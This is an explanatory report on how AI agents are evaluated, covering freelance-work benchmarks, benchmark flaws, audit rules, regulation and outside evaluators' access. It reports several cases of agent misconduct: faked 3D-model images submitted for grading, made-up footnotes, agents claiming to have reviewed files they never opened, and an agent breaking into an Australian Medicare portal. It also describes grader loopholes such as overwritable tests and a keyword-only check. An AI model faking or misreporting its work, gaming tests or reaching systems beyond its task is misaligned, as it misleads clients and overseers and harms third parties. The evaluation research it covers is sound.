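The choice of tasks also affects which model ranks first. The two leaders score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index, but Fable 5.2 did far better on Epoch's own work. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance, but considered it bad at software engineering. A company choosing an agent would therefore learn more by trying several on its own work than by reading one ranking.

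### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025) for the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. It has 240 real projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese press report by 新智元. The projects span 23 fields, including architecture, animation, data analysis and web applications. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, and the projects were worth over $144,000 in total.

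The agent receives the client's instructions and files and must deliver finished work. Human evaluators compare it with what the paid professional delivered and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

| Agent | Results published | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Cowork | Early to mid-2026 | 4.2% |
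| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% |

The July figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some reports, including Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464*, gave Fable 5 a rate of 16.1%. That figure covered only 218 projects, because US export controls had interrupted the test. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6%, still well above the other models' rates. Developers have since released stronger models, including Fable 5.2.

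Better scaffolding explains part of the rise since 2025. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the agent had a machine with over 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours for each project. A second agent criticised the work as a demanding client might, and the first agent revised it. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project, three times that of the other models, because it costs more to run.

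These rates are far below the same models' scores on coding benchmarks, largely because the work is different. Many of the projects require an agent to operate graphical programs, which agents have done poorly. In February, Ho cited a METR finding that time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's headline figures. At the high end of that range, a five-hour horizon could shrink to about three minutes. 新智元 also reports that the projects that took people longer were not reliably harder for AI, so a time horizon measured on programming tasks is a poor guide to this kind of work.

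The low rates therefore don't show that agents fail at most paid programming. A second freelancer might also score below 100%, because clients and evaluators can reasonably disagree about what is acceptable.

The index also shows how much work good grading can take. When the Center for AI Safety tried AI graders, the graders overrated GPT-5.5 by a factor of nearly three and Opus 4.8 by about 2.5, though they ranked the models in roughly the right order. In one 3D-modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked pictures of its 3D model. A grader could discover this only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its shape, so a client who looked only at the pictures might have paid for the work.

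### What a workplace adds

Even a realistic test usually gives the agent only the files it needs. At work, an agent may have to search through years of documents, some of them outdated. To measure this difference, *WorkWorlds* (2026) built a simulated company before choosing the tasks. Agents met 76.7% of the grading criteria when experts had prepared the environment for the task, but only 68.0% when they had everything an employee could see.

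Instructions in deployment are often unclear too. A benchmark's creators normally try to state everything the agent needs, but a customer may not know what they want until they see a first version. An agent that guesses wrong can do many hours of competent work on the wrong thing. In a test, it just fails one task, but at work someone also has to notice the misunderstanding and perhaps undo changes that other people have started to use.

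A company may rely on an agent's code for years, which is partly why maintainers reject so much of it even when it works. Companies also move databases and update software libraries, so an agent that did a job reliably in March may fail at it in September even if nobody has changed the agent. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests over time and deliberately varying the conditions.

Checking an agent's work can be a greater burden than the errors it prevents. Suppose an agent completes 100 jobs and gets 95 right. A person might find the five errors by checking ten jobs if the agent's stated confidence separates good work from bad, but would otherwise have to check all 100. The agent's final report may not help, since agents on OverclaimBench often claimed to have reviewed files they never opened. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of over 80,000 people in which the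 most common concern about AI was unreliability, including the burden of checking.

A test may never reveal rare errors. An agent that makes a disastrous mistake once in 1,000 jobs has about a 90% chance of completing a 100-job test without making one. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000, a tester would need about 3,000 independent jobs without a disaster. For comparison, the US aviation regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

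An agent can succeed at almost every job and still not be worth using. If it saves $20 per job over 1,000 jobs but makes one mistake that costs $50,000, the net loss is about $30,000.

An agent came close to making a serious mistake during the February test. While copying an article to Epoch's newsletter, which had over 10,000 subscribers, it made up the footnotes, and at one point its cursor hovered over the "publish" button. The agent did not click, and Ho intervened. An ordinary benchmark would have counted publishing the article as one more failed task.

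### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent went far beyond its task. According to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026), it was doing health research when it broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files.

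Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the agent got in, without an account or a password, by making the server run instructions sent through the public page for requesting reports. Bot Mutiny counts four government systems that the agent reached, but Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026) describes three of them as only potentially compromised.

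OpenAI did not discover the 18 June break-in until mid-August, while reviewing earlier training and evaluation activity after the Hugging Face incident. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the break-in, by emailing a public inbox. Staff read the email the next day and informed Australia's signals intelligence agency four days later. OpenAI later said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

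The agent broke into real servers, apparently during training or evaluation rather than while a customer was using it. Someone who graded only its research might have given it full marks without learning how it got the data. Rabanser and colleagues use a language model and a list of rules for each benchmark to look for harmful steps in the logs. This can catch a break-in only if the rules cover it and someone runs the check. OpenAI had the records for about two months before it found the problem.

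The incident shows that a failure can harm people who never agreed to use the agent, which a success rate does not measure. One incident cannot show how often agents behave this way.

### Where real work is easier

In other ways, tests are harsher than ordinary work. Most give an agent one attempt, with no chance to ask a question or respond to comments. Benchmarks also include tasks that an experienced user would not give the agent, having learned from earlier failures which jobs suit it.

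Human review also makes imperfect agents usable. Rabanser and colleagues argue that coding assistants became popular despite their unreliability because a programmer approves the work before it takes effect. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a good assistant, but it would be unacceptable if nobody reviewed its work first.

Feedback does not always fix a poor first attempt, though. In February, Ho asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article from survey results and gave it about 40 comments over two rounds of feedback. The model added the missing graphs and links, but new problems appeared and many inaccuracies remained. Ho concluded that starting from scratch would be easier. Newer models may need fewer comments.

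Epoch's basic charts suit this kind of help better. Someone who knows the data can check a simple chart quickly, and a bad chart does little harm before it is published. If an agent had an 80% chance of making a good chart on each independent try, a person who discarded the bad ones would need an average of 1.25 tries per good chart.

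## What standards exist for evaluating agents, and who is able to check?

Researchers keep finding the same faults in tests of agents, and some have written rules for avoiding them, but following these rules is mostly voluntary. For unreleased models, only people the developer gives access to can check anything.

### A checklist for benchmarks

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, proposed the Agentic Benchmark Checklist after studying 17 widely used benchmarks. It has three parts:

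1. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if, and only if, it has the skill the task is supposed to test. Creators should keep the answers out of the agent's reach, clear away leftovers from earlier tasks and show that each task is solvable.
2. Outcome validity means that a pass shows the agent really did the task. Tests of code should cover unusual inputs, for instance, and anyone who uses a language model as a grader should show that it agrees with people.
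3. Reporting is what creators tell their readers. They should publish the tasks and the grading code, guard against contamination, estimate how much known flaws change the scores, and give margins of error and baselines.

Zhu and colleagues then applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had faults in task validity, seven had faults in outcome validity, and all ten fell short on reporting. Eight had design weaknesses that their creators had not acknowledged.

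| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline cases | Some requests are impossible, and an agent passes them by doing nothing | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer | The agent can overwrite the tests | An agent could score 100% without doing any task |
| KernelBench | The tests cover too few kinds of input | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | The grading accepts some padded or empty answers | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
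| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites have changed, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low |

The figures for τ-bench and SWE-Lancer are what an agent could score by exploiting the fault. They don't show that real agents did so. Still, an agent built on GPT-4o solved only 35% of the airline cases, which is worse than an agent that does nothing would score.

SWE-Lancer locked its tests in a password-protected archive. But anyone can list and overwrite the files in such an archive without the password, so an agent could replace each test with one that always passes.

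The KernelBench figure comes from kernels that Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer produced. The tests varied the numbers given to each kernel but not the shape of the data or its layout in memory, so kernels that would have failed on other shapes or layouts counted as correct.

Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security flaws in websites. In one kind of attack, the agent makes a database pause and infers information from the delay. The grader checked only whether the database's log contained the command "SLEEP", so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in its request. This fault alone raised scores by 32.5 percentage points.

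The checklist is better for finding faults than for ranking benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues gave a benchmark one point for each item it met, so it loses the same one point whether it omits a margin of error or lets an agent score 100% without doing any work.

### Shared runs, costs and logs

Even a sound benchmark gives misleading comparisons if everyone runs it differently. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* by running nine models with the same software on nine benchmarks covering coding, science, web browsing and customer service. Only two of the benchmarks had previously been used to test four or more of these models in the same scaffold.

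The team recorded the cost of every run and published all the logs. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000 in total. On eight of the nine benchmarks, a cheaper run was at least as accurate as the most expensive one. On a web-browsing benchmark, one combination of model and scaffold cost $171 and another cost $1,577, though their accuracy differed by two percentage points. Setting a model to reason for longer left accuracy the same or lower in 21 of 36 comparisons.

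A language model then searched some of the logs for particular kinds of behaviour, and people checked a sample of what it found. In eight cases on one benchmark, an agent had found the answers online. Some agents booked a flight with the wrong credit card, an error that ordinarily gets the same score as giving no answer.

The logs also showed that in roughly 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks, the agent had run into a problem with the test setup, such as a crashed browser or a missing file. These problems may not have caused all of the failures, but they probably lowered some scores.

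Kapoor and colleagues caught one of their own mistakes this way. After paying for runs that used a scaffold from τ-bench's official code, they discovered that the scaffold's instructions contained real examples from the benchmark, so they threw out those results.

Published logs let others look for such mistakes without paying for the runs again. Repeating the runs exactly is harder, because some providers change the model behind a name without notice. The results are now old, since the newest models tested date from 2025. The leaderboard and the checklist also share several authors, including Kapoor, so they are not independent assessments of the field.

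### No leaderboard without an audit trail

Ganhotra would make this kind of openness a condition of publishing any score. Under the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail", whoever publishes a score would also have to report:

- how people reviewed the tasks, and which tasks they removed;
- which unstated details the tests require, such as the name of a function;
- what they did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains;
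- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro would not have met this standard. OpenAI published its overall finding but not its verdict on each task, so outsiders can't use the audit to recalculate a model's score using only the sound tasks.

The rule would be expensive to follow. OpenAI had five engineers review each suspicious task in Pro, which a small academic team could hardly afford. But once somebody has done the audit, much of the trail costs little to produce, and companies that advertise with a score can afford to check it. Ganhotra wants the rule to apply to companies' private benchmarks too.

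### Law and official guidance

Official documents differ in both their legal force and their subject:

| Document | Force | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits required from January 2028 | Large developers of the most advanced AI |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Commitments that companies accept by signing | General-purpose AI models |
| NIST AI 800-2, draft of January 2026 | Voluntary guidance | Benchmark tests of language models and agents |
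| CAISI's advice on cheating | Voluntary suggestions | Tests of agents in particular |

The two voluntary documents come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft and described its three parts: choosing a benchmark that suits the purpose, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. In response, researchers at Princeton University argued that evaluators should make reliability an aim as well as accuracy.

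CAISI based its other document on its own tests, in which agents had used their tools to cheat, as Hamin and Edelman explain. CAISI suggests that evaluators read the logs with help from AI, close loopholes, and put clear rules in the instructions. It also suggests agreeing on what agents may do in each benchmark. Such agreement would help a good deal, because some testers now allow web searches and others block them, so their scores are not comparable.

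CAISI also runs its own tests, including automated tests of software engineering, according to a March presentation by NIST (2026). In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release, as Signal and Syntax's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing* reports.

Staff at the UK AI Security Institute helped write the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, and the institute publishes Inspect, a free program for running evaluations.

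The binding rules apply to developers, and none of those in the table is specific to agents. According to Mint Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the Illinois law will require frontier AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries. Companies that sign the EU code must give qualified outside evaluators adequate access, information and time. California and New York have also passed laws on frontier developers, and METR summarises these laws in a guide for companies' staff.

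A compliance audit checks whether a company follows the rules that apply to it, but not necessarily whether its agent can do what the company advertises. Anyone who wants to know that will still have to rely on voluntary tests.

### The terms on which outsiders get in

The agreements between developers and evaluators largely determine what the public learns about unreleased models. On 14 October 2026, METR published its approach to work under such agreements, which it then applied in its November review of Anthropic's views on automated research. In that review, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information.

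Without this right, a reader couldn't tell a complete report from a censored one. But the right lets readers learn only that something is missing, as happened with METR's other autumn assessment.

Companies' powers have varied by project. In 2025, METR left some details out of its public evaluation of GPT-5, including part of a checklist of assurances and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. Sato, who works at METR, listed the omissions and wrote that they had not affected METR's conclusions or tone.

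Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided their most capable internal models for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies could decide which non-public evidence the report included but had no editorial control, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's summary. Anthropic did have a veto over the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but this was under older terms, and the reviewers expected later projects to have different ones.

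METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations made or directed by employees of the leading developers. It raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to METR's *Updates*, so it does not need the companies' money.

In October, Anthropic began giving METR employee-like access, which covers six people. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that they have company computers and desks, and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their risk analysis but can require redactions of some sensitive findings.

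Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. Evaluators can instead see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, compared this arrangement to bank supervision, in which officials sometimes work inside a bank. Gyges rejects the comparison because a bank cannot send its regulator away. The criticism is sound, but it supports giving evaluators legal powers, not reducing their access in the meantime.

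OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but pointed out that the agreements fall short of the September pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators the same access as employees.

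Companies have a legitimate reason to be careful about giving outsiders access, since each one could leak information. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and lets only small groups see the most sensitive. Even so, attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Access alone is not enough. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, EconoTimes reports. An evaluator who sees confidential data once can report the findings, but nobody else can repeat the analysis.

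### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators inside a company also depend on its staff to explain the data and point out problems. In autumn 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised doubts about how freely staff can do this.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported on 2 October that some of the allegedly shared information may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. A week later, OpenAI defended the dismissals as a response to a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

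The three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired dispute its reasons. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. The researchers' letter states that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

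Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not explained what the researchers did wrong. An employee could talk to an evaluator as part of their job and still share something that a policy forbids. Either way, other employees will probably tell evaluators less if they don't know which conversations could get them fired. The three researchers feared that the company's messages about their dismissal had already discouraged open disagreement. A clear written rule about what staff may tell an evaluator would reduce this risk and make real violations easier to prove.

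### Public tests and private ones

Anyone can rerun a public test and search it for faults, as Zhu and colleagues did, but its answers leak into models' training data. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study of two older coding benchmarks, which found a gap of 32% to 62.5% between models' performance on the problems most similar to their training data and their performance on the least similar ones. Familiar problems may also be easier, so leaks may not explain the whole gap.

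Private tests stay out of training data for longer, but readers have to trust whoever runs them. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported a score of 73.1% on an internal benchmark called Expert-SWE, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI gave no results for other companies' models and disclosed nothing about the benchmark's tasks or how it had checked them.

Readers cannot tell whether the 4.6-point improvement was more than luck without knowing the number of tasks. If there were 200 tasks and the two scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.5 points, so the improvement could easily be chance. With 2,000 tasks, the standard error would be about 1.4 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

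Outside testers also have trouble keeping tasks private, because testing a commercial model usually requires them to send the tasks to its developer's servers and trust the developer not to train on them.

One compromise is to keep collecting new problems and record their dates, as LiveCodeBench does, so that testers can use only those that appeared after a model's training ended. Another is to divide a benchmark at random and publish only half. Outsiders can then inspect the public half for faults, and testers can compare scores on the two halves to see whether leaks have raised the public score.

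Suppose each half has 100 tasks, and an agent scores 85% on the public half and 70% on the private one. Because the split was random, the two halves should be about equally hard. The 15-point difference is about two and a half times its standard error, so it probably comes from leaked answers rather than luck, and the private score is the better guide to the agent's ability. A small leak would be harder to detect, since a five-point gap could easily be chance.

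### Reading a new claim

Larkspur, the invented company with the invoicing program, now announces that its new agent "completes 84% of real software jobs without human help". The old agent completed 70%. Larkspur adds that an independent evaluator has validated the result. A careful buyer asks seven questions and gets these answers:

1. What were the jobs? Larkspur chose 50 from its own customers and keeps them private. The new agent completed 42. The score therefore applies to jobs that Larkspur picked, and other jobs may be harder.
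2. What counts as completing a job? The code has to pass Larkspur's hidden tests. No maintainer has read it, so some of it may be unfit to merge.
3. What would an agent score by doing nothing? Five of the requests are impossible, and an agent passes them by leaving the code alone. Both agents passed all five. Without them, the new agent completed 37 of 45 jobs, or 82%.
4. Has anyone read the logs? Larkspur has, and it found that the new agent copied a published fix in six of those 37 jobs. The score is 69% if the six count as failures, or 79% if the buyer leaves them out.
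5. Is the new agent better than the old one? The old agent completed 30 of the same 45 jobs, or 67%, but nobody has read its logs. Each agent had one attempt per job, and each score has a standard error of six or seven points. The new agent may be much better or hardly better at all.
6. How much help and money did it need? Larkspur's engineers restarted the agent on four jobs, so "without human help" is not quite true. The average job cost $90 in model fees.
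7. What did the evaluator do? It reran the agent on the same 50 jobs with the same tests, and Larkspur did not pay it. Larkspur could redact the report, but the evaluator could disclose any redactions and stated that there were none. The evaluator confirmed the count, but it did not check whether the jobs were typical or the code was good.

The buyer can reasonably believe that the new agent passes Larkspur's tests on about 70% to 80% of the jobs that are possible. To decide whether to pay for it, the buyer could give both agents 20 recent jobs from its backlog and ask the people who maintain the code to judge the results without knowing which agent wrote them. Twenty jobs would reveal only a large difference, but they would be work the buyer needs done.
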